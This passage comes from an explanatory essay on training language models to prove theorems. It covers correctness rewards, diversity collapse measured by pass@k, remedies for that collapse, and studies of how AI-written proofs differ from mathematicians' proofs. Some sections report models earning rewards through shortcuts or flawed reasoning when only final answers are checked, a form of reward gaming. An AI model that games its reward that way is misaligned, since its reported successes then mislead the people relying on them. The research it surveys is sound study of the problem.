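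The derivation does not imply that a trained model will write dull proofs. If the base model had used elimination 15 times as often as the other method, ideal training would have preserved that ratio too. Any tendency the model has toward insightful proofs must come from something other than the correctness reward, such as the human mathematics it first learned to predict.

### Chen and Jiang's four arguments

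Some writers go further and argue that such rules work against creativity. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, give four reasons: proofs in prose are ambiguous, novelty cannot be computed, success is rare, and the rules favor safe imitation. These arguments differ in strength, and not all concern creativity.

Ambiguity makes any proof harder to check, whether or not it is creative. Mathematicians leave out steps they consider obvious, and Chen and Jiang point out that a machine would need almost complete background knowledge to decide whether each omission is acceptable. Checking therefore takes a lot of work, but recent work suggests it is possible. *LeanSide* (2026) translated students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged only 2% of the translations unfaithful when the student's step was correct, but 18% when it was incorrect, which is when a checker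 most needs an accurate translation. The rate was higher for incorrect steps partly because the software had corrected students' mistakes to get the code to compile.

Language models can also grade prose directly, with uneven results. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that a human grader gave 2 points. Kimi K2.5 gave it an average of 1.94 over 16 attempts without a marking scheme, but the maximum of 7 every time when it had one. The marking scheme did not inflate the strongest graders' scores in this way. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used automatic grading for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad but still had every solution reviewed by hand. The review showed that small faults in the wording of the marking schemes had often misled the model judges.

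The argument about novelty is closer to creativity. Chen and Jiang call novelty non-computable because a judge would have to compare the meaning of a proof with every existing proof, which they consider infeasible in practice. They don't show that no program could ever judge it. The experience of Feng and colleagues partly supports their argument. Their longest task was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, and the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as they looked. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled one of the problems. The search took a lot of work, but people managed it, and the AI system itself found earlier solutions to five problems.

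Novelty is also different from insight. The elimination argument is old, but it is still the better explanation. Chen and Jiang acknowledge that a reward for being different might favour mistakes and padding. They make a stronger point elsewhere in the book, that the value of a new idea may become clear only decades later. No amount of computation during training can reveal that later value, though this is an objection to rewarding importance more than to rewarding a good explanation.

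Rare success makes every kind of reinforcement learning harder. A proof gets no reward until it is complete, so the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, this happens in more than 99% of groups of eight. The problem is worse for unusual proofs, because the base model rarely writes them. But developers can make success less rare. On a very hard problem, AlphaProof generates variants of the problem, including simpler ones, and trains on them for days. By Chen and Jiang's own account, this often led to strategies that the general model had missed after days of searching, and AlphaProof sometimes found proofs unlike the known human ones.

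Chen and Jiang argue that a model will learn safe imitation, writing cautious, wordy proofs modelled on familiar ones because these reliably earn the reward. This argument about creativity is partly right. Suppose a model tries a routine method half the time and a clever one half the time, and that the routine method succeeds in 60% of attempts and the clever one in 20%. With exp(1/β) again at 100, the formula gives the routine method 74% of the attempts after training. The clever method's share falls from 50% to 26% because it fails more often. Among the correct proofs, though, the routine ones outnumber the clever ones by 3 to 1 both before and after training, so the reward has no bias against cleverness as such. If the clever method had been more reliable, its share would have risen instead. Wordiness isn't always safe either, since AlphaProof receives a small penalty for every tactic.

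### What if only an insightful proof works?

A strong argument for correctness rules is that they can reward insight without measuring it. On problems where routine methods fail, a model can earn the reward only by finding the right idea.

In the tournament example, suppose the organiser abolishes rounds and may pair any two surviving players at any time. The task is to prove that the number of matches is 63 whatever the organiser does. Adding up fixed rounds no longer proves this, but the elimination argument still does. If the base model finds that argument 2% of the time and is otherwise wrong, the same calculation gives a rate of 2 / (2 + 0.98), or 67%, after training, compared with only 6% when the dull proof was available. With the smaller β of 0.04, the model would use the elimination argument almost every time.

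AI's results on open problems strengthen the reply. For example, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture of Erdős in May 2026. Developers can also act on the reply by training models on problems that routine methods cannot solve.

It is hard to guarantee that a problem can be solved only with a creative idea. Models can carry out calculations too tedious for a person, so a problem that forces a human to find an idea may not force a model to. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that many models produced pages of algebra instead of a geometric argument on the two geometry problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The base model must also find the idea occasionally for training to reinforce it. Training that multiplies the idea's probability by 100 has no effect if that probability is zero,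 and if it is one in a billion, the idea will almost certainly never appear during training.

The reply also depends on which rule is used. Answer matching would give full marks to a model that answered 63 after wrongly assuming ordinary rounds. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found something similar on real problems. When models reached correct answers, their reasoning tended to be worse on hard problems than on easy ones, and on many of the hard problems it stayed poor throughout training. The harder problems had favoured shortcuts. A proof checker would block most of these shortcuts, but it would not reward a model for making the idea easy to see. A Lean proof could bury the elimination argument under hundreds of lines about lists of players and still receive a reward of 1.

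## Does training on correctness narrow the range of ideas a model tries?

Ideally, training on a correctness reward would keep correct solutions in the same proportions relative to one another as in the base model. In practice, the model usually gets better at solving problems on the first attempt, but its attempts become more alike, and it can lose solutions to hard problems that the base model would have found given enough attempts. Researchers call this diversity collapse. It matters for creativity because training can reinforce an unusual idea only if the model sometimes tries it.

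### Success in one attempt and in many

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones and use an estimate that Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) give in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*:

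1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of selections of k attempts that contain no success. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 selections, and 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Putting p = 0.2 into the first formula would give 0.49, but that shortcut underestimates on average.

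Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model has a 0.9 chance of solving each of half the problems in a test and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 0.45, and its pass@100 is only 0.50 because extra attempts don't help with problems it cannot solve. Another model has a 0.05 chance of solving each problem in the test, so its pass@1 is 0.05 but its pass@100 is 0.99. The first model is better for someone who wants one answer now, while the second is better for someone who can generate 100 attempts and use a proof checker to find a correct one.

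### Does the training add any new ability?

While developing GRPO, Shao and colleagues noticed that it raised pass@1 without widening the set of problems their model could solve. The dispute began in earnest when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this pattern much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared each base model with a version trained by RLVR on six sets of mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school exercises to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The models included Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta.

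The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that includes a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

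Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ways to reason. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. On two problems they examined closely, the base model also gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms produced similar results. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k at every k.

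The conclusion depends on what counts as a new ability. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to practical numbers of attempts. Even so, raising the chance of a solution from one in 10,000 to one in two makes a large practical difference, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

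One reply is that earlier experiments kept to a single field and stopped before real exploration began. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this suspicion to a separate group, Liu and colleagues, who saw new patterns of reasoning emerge but also a loss of pass@k. Short training alone is unlikely to explain the narrowing, since pass@256 fell further the longer Yue and colleagues trained.

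Wen and colleagues objected to pass@k as a measure. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of about 64%. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also sound, using a judge model to check the reasoning and inspecting doubtful cases by hand. By this count, their model, trained from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was smaller on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

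Guessing probably explains some of the base models' success at large k, but it cannot explain all of it. A lucky guess earns no credit in Lean, yet He and colleagues found that GRPO clearly improved pass@k only up to about k = 16. With several hundred attempts per theorem, the base model did better. Kruszewski and colleagues reproduced this result.

### Training on problems the model has already solved

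In June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*: training may teach new abilities while destroying old ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts. If that is its true success rate, its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can improve pass@1, but it can barely raise pass@256 and may make the model's solutions more alike.

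Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the training went into problems it had nearly mastered. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

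Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves no training signal when every attempt fails, so they gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean. This makes those attempts less probable and everything else, including rare correct solutions, slightly more probable. Training this way raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult test sets. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

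Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, though the model stopped solving a larger number of others. This is good evidence against treating a fall in pass@256 as proof that training teaches nothing. The gains are hard to interpret, however, because a problem with a success rate of one in 1,000 has a 77% chance of showing no success in 256 attempts. Some of the "new" abilities may therefore be old ones that the first round of sampling missed, a possibility Chen and colleagues checked separately.

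Their practical remedy weights each problem by how much more training on it should improve pass@k, and skips problems where the expected benefit is small. It also gives correct attempts less weight than wrong ones. The results show what the method gains and what it costs:

| Model | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
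| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Weighted training | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain over the base model there amounts to three problems. Stopping training after five epochs is a cruder remedy that also recovers part of the loss.

### How a correct method disappears

The narrowing has at least two causes that work together. One is that training most strongly reinforces the methods the model already uses most. In the earlier tournament example, the model solves the problem by adding up the rounds 30% of the time and by the elimination argument 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. Its success rate is 0.32, so both correct methods have the same advantage, 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

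Suppose each solution has an adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. On average, a policy-gradient step changes each logit in proportion to p × A, the solution's probability times its advantage. With a step size of 1, the logit for adding the rounds rises by 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.204, while the logit for elimination rises by only 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.014. The ratio between the two methods' probabilities therefore grows from 15 to 1 to about 18 to 1, and the next step favours the common method a little more strongly. A KL penalty would eventually pull the ratio back towards 15 to 1, but many training runs use a tiny penalty or none.

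The other cause is chance. Elimination does not appear in 0.98^8, or 85%, of groups of eight attempts. In those groups it gets no reinforcement, and it usually loses probability as the common method gains. Even two methods that start out equally likely can end up with different probabilities, because one will happen to appear more often in the early groups.

In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) isolated the effect of chance using a toy model with 300 possible responses, including two sets of correct ones that represented two methods. Even when the methods began with equal probability and earned equal rewards, training made one more likely than the other, and smaller groups of sampled responses generally made the imbalance worse. They also ran 900 trials with various group sizes, penalties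 and starting proportions. In 92.4% of them, one method became so rare within 1,000 steps that it would appear less than once per group on average. Only 2.6% of those methods recovered during the next 200 steps.

He and colleagues saw a similar bias in language models writing real Lean proofs. They ranked the 32 attempts at each theorem by probability and checked which of the correct ones had become more probable after training. GRPO usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, and almost never did so for the least likely ones. The researchers attribute this to how the optimiser works in practice, because the GRPO objective itself does not favour common proofs.

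Researchers often track the narrowing through entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. Two methods used equally often have an entropy of 0.69. If the model uses one of them 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.06. In practice researchers usually compute it over the choice of the next token. Ba and colleagues quote an approximate rule for how one training step changes it:

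change in H ≈ −(step size) × Cov(log p, p × A).

When the options the model already prefers also tend to earn positive advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls, an effect known as entropy collapse. Kruszewski and colleagues found that a model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof of one theorem in all 16 attempts.

Restoring randomness after training varies a model's wording but does not bring back methods it has stopped using. Yue and colleagues raised their trained model's sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

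### Can a model run out of strategies?

A model that has lost most of its methods may eventually get worse even at pass@1. Huang, Xu and Li (October 2026) reported in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that five common training recipes improved accuracy for a while and then made it drop abruptly, in both Qwen and Microsoft's Phi models. They attribute the drop to strategy collapse, in which the model concentrates on a single strategy for each problem.

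Huang and colleagues define a strategy by how solutions affect each other in training, without reference to mathematical meaning. Two solutions share a strategy if a training step that reinforces one also reinforces the other, and if steps based on any other solution affect both almost identically. To see whether this matches ordinary usage, they had a language model label solutions to MATH problems by method. Solutions with the same label reinforced each other much more strongly than solutions with different labels.

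The argument for collapse rests on two theorems. The first shows that, under certain assumptions about the learning rate and the length of solutions, GRPO and two related algorithms will very probably train a model to put nearly all its probability for a given problem on one strategy. The second shows that a model needs some minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy across varied problems. If training keeps reducing the number of usable strategies, accuracy must eventually fall. A third theorem shows that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent the concentration when one strategy earns sufficiently more reward than the others. This theorem does not apply to two strategies that both always succeed, because they earn the same reward.

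The sudden drop does not always happen within a practical length of training. Huang and colleagues expect occasional runs to avoid it, and in the 20-epoch run by Chen and colleagues, accuracy on unseen problems levelled off at about 72% without collapsing.

Huang and colleagues also propose an early warning. For each attempt i in a group, let v(i) be the direction in which the model's output logits would have to move to make that attempt more likely. The warning index is

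|Σ v(i)|² / Σ |v(i)|².

It equals 1 if the directions are unrelated and the number of attempts if they are all identical. In the experiments, it passed an alarm level of 1.013 well before accuracy fell.

To prevent collapse, they had another language model suggest several methods for each training problem, without any calculations or answers. The model in training then made a separate group of attempts with each suggestion, and an extra term in the objective stopped any one method from pulling far ahead of the others. At test time, the model proposed its own method. Qwen's accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with competing training recipes, and Phi's was up to 11.5 points higher. The suggestions may have introduced ideas that the model would not have found alone, so the gain may not come only from preserving the model's own variety.

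### Paying more for unlikely solutions

A simple way to counter the bias towards common solutions is to pay more for rare ones. He and colleagues did this for Lean proofs with what they call an unlikeliness reward. They rank the G attempts at a theorem from the most to the least probable, and give attempt i the reward

r(i) = R(i) × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank(i)) / G),

where R(i) is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. A valid proof that is the most probable attempt earns about 0.75, and one that is the least probable earns about 1. Failed proofs still earn nothing, however unusual they are. Since He and colleagues still skip groups with uniform results, the model never trains on rarity alone.

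The unlikeliness reward was tested on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing Lean proofs, with 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems. The model solved 7,707 theorems without any training, 7,860 while training with GRPO, and 8,065 while training with the unlikeliness reward, a stronger KL penalty and two updates per batch instead of one. In that last run, the number of distinct proofs fell at first and then recovered, whereas in the other runs it kept falling. The stronger penalty alone stopped pass@k from deteriorating but did not substantially improve it.

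Later tests of the unlikeliness reward were less favourable. Kruszewski and colleagues used the same model and a similar set of theorems, and found that it raised pass@1 but hardly changed pass@256. Li and colleagues tried it with answer matching on two small Qwen models and found that it lowered accuracy. The larger model's average pass@1 fell from 36.7% to 23.8%, and its pass@8 from 59.9% to 56.5%. One plausible reason is that an improbable proof accepted by Lean is still valid, whereas answer matching can also reward improbable text that reaches the right answer through muddled reasoning or luck.

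An improbable text may also be an ordinary solution in odd wording. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards rare methods instead of rare texts. A larger model from the same family sorts all eight attempts at a problem by their main idea. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two uses of the quadratic formula count as one method even if the algebra looks different, while factoring into (x − 2)(x − 3) counts as another. If f attempts share a method, the training procedure divides the usual GRPO advantage of each by f^α, where α is between 0 and 1.

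Suppose three attempts succeed with the formula, one succeeds by factoring, and four fail using other methods. GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of 1. With α = 1, each formula attempt gets 0.33 instead, while the factoring attempt still gets 1.

The formula has two drawbacks. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero, so dividing by f does not encourage the rare method. The division also applies to failures, so a failed attempt gets a larger penalty if its method is rare. This could make the model less likely to try a promising method that it has not yet learned to carry out.

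Hu and colleagues still got encouraging results on AIME problems. Averaged over all k from 1 to 128, the pass@k of their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.207 before training, 0.184 after GRPO and 0.242 after training with the new reward. For 20 AIME problems, they also collected published human methods and counted how many the model found in 32 attempts. The model trained with the new reward found more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five methods, up from two. They did not report the same count for GRPO, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from rewarding rarity.

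### Changing what the training preserves

Another group of remedies leaves the reward alone and changes how training treats the base model's solutions. Kruszewski and colleagues start from the ideal result, a model that discards every wrong solution and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. They trace the loss of variety to the measure of distance from that target, since the usual RLVR objective minimises the reverse KL divergence,

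KL(q, t) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/t(y)),

where q is the trained model and t is the target. In the tournament example, t gives 93.75% to adding the rounds and 6.25% to elimination. A model that always adds the rounds has a divergence of log(1/0.9375), only 0.065, so there is little pressure to bring elimination back. The forward divergence, KL(t, q), would be infinite, because the model gives zero probability to something that the target includes. However, a model that tries to cover everything in the target can end up giving some probability to bad solutions as well.

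Kruszewski and colleagues used a family of divergences with a parameter α that runs from the forward version at 0 to the reverse version at 1. On a test set of 200 Lean theorems, α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods they compared, with pass@1 well above the base model's. Values of about 0.995 and above matched ordinary reinforcement learning on pass@1 and typically beat it on pass@256, though their pass@256 was lower than at α = 0.25. No setting was best on both measures, so a developer has to choose between reliable first attempts and a wider search.

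Li and colleagues instead save correct solutions from the base model and, during training, reinforce those that the model has become less likely to produce. They first sample 128 solutions to each problem and save up to three correct ones that differ as much as possible. They then train the model to reproduce a saved solution only if its average log-probability per token has fallen below the base model's. The solution's weight is 1 − e^(−b), where b is the size of that drop. If b is log 2, so that a typical token has become half as likely, the weight is 0.5.

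On Li and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised average pass@1 from 36.7% to 41.2% and pass@8 from 59.9% to 61.1%, while GRPO reached 37.9% and 60.2%. The model also kept most of its old solutions. Training made no more than 4% of the base model's correct solutions ten or more times less probable, even among solutions the researchers had not saved. The method cannot bring back an approach that the base model did not produce in the first sampling, and they did not test whether the benefit holds at hundreds of attempts.

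In August 2026 Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, an older approach that tries out different models instead of different texts. This method adds random noise to the model's parameters to make 32 slightly different copies, scores each copy's answers, and moves the original model's parameters towards those of the copies that did well.

Different copies are good at different problems, which helps when there are many attempts. If one copy solves a problem with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, one attempt from each succeeds 91% of the time. Two attempts from a single model with the average probability of 0.5 succeed only 75% of the time. Ba and colleagues prove that mixing copies is never worse than using a single model with their average probability. However, the final product is a single model, which keeps the benefit only under further conditions.

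In the experiments, training on correctness often narrowed the range of ideas a model tried. After GRPO training on grade-school problems, models scored below their base versions on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 with about the same computation, though GRPO had the larger average gain in pass@1. The comparison stopped at 32 attempts, where diversity collapse is often only beginning to show.

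All the models trained in these experiments were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. The results show that the standard recipe tends to narrow a model's range and that developers can reduce the effect, though doing so usually lowers pass@1 somewhat. The experiments didn't measure how much narrowing remains in the largest current models, whose developers may already use similar remedies.

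### Is variety the same as creativity?

Pass@k counts problems solved, so it doesn't directly measure the number of ideas behind the solutions. A model that solves every problem by the same laborious method on every attempt has a perfect pass@k. However, Kruszewski and colleagues found that models which used a wider range of tactics and cited a wider range of earlier theorems generally had higher pass@256. But a wide range of tactics can also come from small technical choices that mathematicians wouldn't call different ideas.

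Direct measures of variety also count worthless attempts. One diversity-promoting method that Li and colleagues tested raised the share of unique equations in a small model's attempts to 98.7%, from 51.3% for the base model. But pass@1 fell from 20.9% to 5.3%, so most of that variety was evidently worthless. Counting only correct solutions would exclude much of the nonsense, but it would still reward pointless detours.

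Hu and colleagues come closer to what mathematicians care about when they count methods that people recognise as distinct. But their list contains only published methods, so a model would get no credit for finding a new one. Their training reward is also limited because it measures how rare a method is among eight attempts by one model. A method that is rare among those attempts may still be well known to mathematicians, or may be rare because it is clumsy.

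In the tournament problem, a model could add up the rounds from first to last, add them from last to first, or count each half of the draw separately. Its solutions would be more varied than those of a model that always uses the elimination argument, but they would show less insight. Variety still matters, because a judge able to recognise the better argument could reward it only if it appeared among the attempts.

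## How do the proofs that models write differ from those of mathematicians?

Mathematicians have begun to describe a recognisable style in the proofs of current models, and many of them dislike it. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites complaints that such proofs are hard to interpret, dwell on trivial details and are "not written for humans". The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt gives a more measured view in a September 2026 interview, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026). In Litt's view, models can work through calculations, combine known techniques and search very large spaces, but they struggle with intuition and the big picture. In a passage reposted by the website traeai, Litt mentions an 800-page AI-generated text that claimed to settle a major problem in algebraic geometry. Litt had not read it and was sure that no other human had either,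 but did not believe its claim.

Impressions like these depend on which proofs a mathematician happens to see. Three studies from 2026 measured the differences, and their results support some of the complaints better than others.

### Comparing correct proofs of competition problems

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems that each have a definite final answer but also require the models to give a full proof. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the answer is right and that the argument has no gaps. On a sample of 200 solutions, its verdict was correct 93.5% of the time. ProofRank compares two models on a problem only if both solved it. Without this condition, the ratings of the strongest models fell, because wrong solutions often look short and simple.

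The benchmark has five measures:

| Measure | How ProofRank computes it |
|---|---|
| Conciseness | GPT-OSS-120B shortens the proof as far as it can without changing the argument. The original word count divided by the new one gives the score, and the proof with the lower score wins. Differences of 10% or less count as ties. |
| Computational ease | GPT-OSS-120B decides which of two proofs relies less on heavy algebra, enumeration and checking of cases. |
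| Cognitive simplicity | GPT-OSS-120B decides which of two proofs is easier to follow, given the techniques and the number of non-obvious connections. |
| Diversity | A model makes four attempts at each of 119 problems. GPT-OSS-120B sorts the correct ones by technique, and the entropy of the result is the score. |
| Adaptivity | A model must solve a problem by a technique taken from a published human solution. There are 445 such requests. |

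A 600-word proof that shrinks to 200 words has a conciseness score of 3. The researchers turned all the pairwise results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which Sa and colleagues had used to rate the beauty of equations. A 400-point lead means winning about 73% of the time. Adaptivity is the only measure on which one direction is clearly better. A shorter proof, for example, isn't always better, because a student may well prefer the longer one.

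These are the ratings of seven of the 13 main models:

| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
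| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

The three most accurate models take the top rating on every measure except diversity. Yet apart from adaptivity (0.89), which requires a correct proof, the other measures have a rank correlation with accuracy of only 0.2 to 0.4. These correlations are low because accuracy hardly predicts the order of the remaining ten models. Qwen3.5, the least accurate of the 13, comes fourth for computational ease, while GLM-5 comes last despite solving many more problems. With so few models, a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

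To check the measures against human opinion, three of the researchers and an outsider with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad compared pairs of proofs. Agreement between two raters was scored as 100% if they had the same preference, 50% if only one had a preference, and 0% if their preferences were opposite. Agreement averaged 84.8% on computational ease and 80.7% on cognitive simplicity. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human raters about equally well (82.1% and 85.3%). On conciseness, the raters' agreement was only 58.2%, because they noticed different kinds of padding. The conciseness rating is therefore a fair measure of how much text a model could delete, but a poor predictor of which proof a given reader will find wordy.

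The raters also judged insight and elegance, which ProofRank does not measure. They agreed on insight 85.1% of the time and on elegance 83.0% of the time. The outsider agreed with the researchers less often on elegance (72.7%), though on only 22 pairs. Elegance correlated moderately with computational ease (0.51), but insight correlated only weakly with cognitive simplicity (0.28). So people can recognise insight in these proofs fairly consistently, and none of the five measures is a good substitute for their judgement.

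One pair of proofs shows that the more insightful proof can be the longer one. The problem asks how many rooks fit on a 2025 × 2025 board if no rook may attack four others. A rook attacks the nearest rook in each direction, so every rook must be the first or last in its row or column. If such a rook is in the interior, the border cell beyond it must be empty. No two interior rooks share the same empty border cell, so there are at most as many rooks as border cells, which is 4 × 2025 − 4 = 8,096. Filling the border with rooks reaches this number. The other solution sorted the rooks into overlapping sets and counted them by inclusion and exclusion. Two raters independently found the border argument more elegant and more insightful. They also found it wordier, and it was longer, at 653 words compared with 526.

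The ratings compare models only with one another, so Petrov and colleagues also grouped the models' correct solutions and published human ones by approach. On average, 24% of a model's solutions used an approach that appeared in none of the human solutions, and 31% of the human solutions had no counterpart among the models'. The difference was largest in number theory, where models often used obscure results from the literature, and in geometry, where 47.3% of GPT-5.4's solutions used an approach not found in the human ones. Models often replaced a geometric argument with coordinates, complex numbers or trigonometry, which fits Litt's description. However, the collection of human solutions was incomplete, so an approach missing from it is not necessarily new.

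### What Lean proofs look like inside

A formal proof only has to pass Lean's checks, whereas a competition solution is at least nominally written for a reader, so formal proofs may show more plainly what a model does when nobody has to follow the argument. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared the proofs in 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics with those in Mathlib, without assessing the worth of the theorems. Aryal measured the complete structure that Lean's kernel checks, including every step that a tactic fills in.

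A toy theorem modelled on one of Aryal's explains the measures:

```
theorem add_slack (x y z : Nat) (h1 : x ≤ y) (h2 : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have h3 : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans h1 h2
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le h3
```

Given x ≤ y (h1) and y ≤ z (h2), one can prove x ≤ z + 1 by first proving an intermediate claim, x ≤ z (h3). Logicians call such a claim a cut, and Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that one can always remove it by inserting its proof wherever the argument uses it. Removing h3 here leaves a single expression, `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans h1 h2)`.

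Count one unit for each lemma or assumption, ignoring details that Lean fills in, and one for introducing a claim. The single expression has 4 units. The version with h3 has 6: one to introduce the claim, three to prove it and two to use it. In general, if the proof of a claim has size s and the argument uses the claim u times, naming it saves space only when

(u − 1) × s > u + 1.

Since h3 has a proof of size 3, it would have to appear three times to offset the size it adds. By this test, 40% of OpenAI's proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

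The other main measure concerns repetition that a writer could have avoided. Suppose a proof has 100 units with every claim removed, and naming each worthwhile repeated piece would reduce it to 50. The available compression is log₂(100/50), or 1 bit. If the writer's own useful claims bring the size down only to 80, they realise log₂(100/80), or 0.32 bits, which is 32% of what was available. Added up over whole collections, this gives:

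| Collection | Proofs larger with their claims | Compression realised | The same, without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing, by the AI system Gauss | 50% | 14% | 33% |

The last column leaves out proofs that call tactics such as omega, which settles arithmetic questions automatically. These tactics insert long, repetitive certificates that no writer could tidy up.

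The percentages make the savings seem larger than they are. Naming every worthwhile repeat would make OpenAI's proofs about 8% smaller on average, and their own useful claims save about 2%. In Mathlib the figures are roughly 3% and 2%. So OpenAI's proofs achieve a smaller share of the possible savings mainly because they contain more repetition, since their claims save about as much as Mathlib's. A claim that saves no space isn't necessarily bad. About three quarters of Mathlib's own claims appear only once after their proof, and h3 arguably makes the toy proof easier to read. The measure also detects only identical repetition, so it doesn't count a general lemma that a mathematician applies to several different cases, even though such lemmas often contain the insight.

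Several apparent differences between OpenAI's proofs and human ones did not hold up under Aryal's controls. OpenAI's proofs have a median of 27 steps per theorem, against 18.5 in Mathlib, but mostly because they call more automation (in 21% of proofs, against 4%). The human research projects, which formalise two hard theorems and have not been through Mathlib's review, are longer still, at 29 steps. They also leave at least as many assumptions unused as OpenAI's proofs do. OpenAI's projects at first seemed to save more space than Mathlib by reusing their own lemmas, but the difference was no longer significant when Aryal expanded the sample from 67 projects to 94. OpenAI's proofs still had more intermediate claims after the controls, even compared with the human research projects.

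Aryal also compared the shapes of individual steps, after removing names and most of the mathematical content. OpenAI's projects were 5.8 times as far from Mathlib as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of the library. Treating each call to an automatic tactic as a single step reduced this to 3.7 times. The same correction reduced the distance for the human research projects from 1.8 times to 1.1, so nearly all of their difference came from automatic tactics. The comparison does not control for subject matter, and some of OpenAI's remaining distance may reflect a choice of problems that involve many inequalities.

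The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, predicts that formal mathematics will split into an intelligible layer, Mathlib, and an unintelligible one that he calls "Mathslop". Aryal's figures give this some support, but ordinary human research code falls between the two in those figures.

### Proving Euclid again

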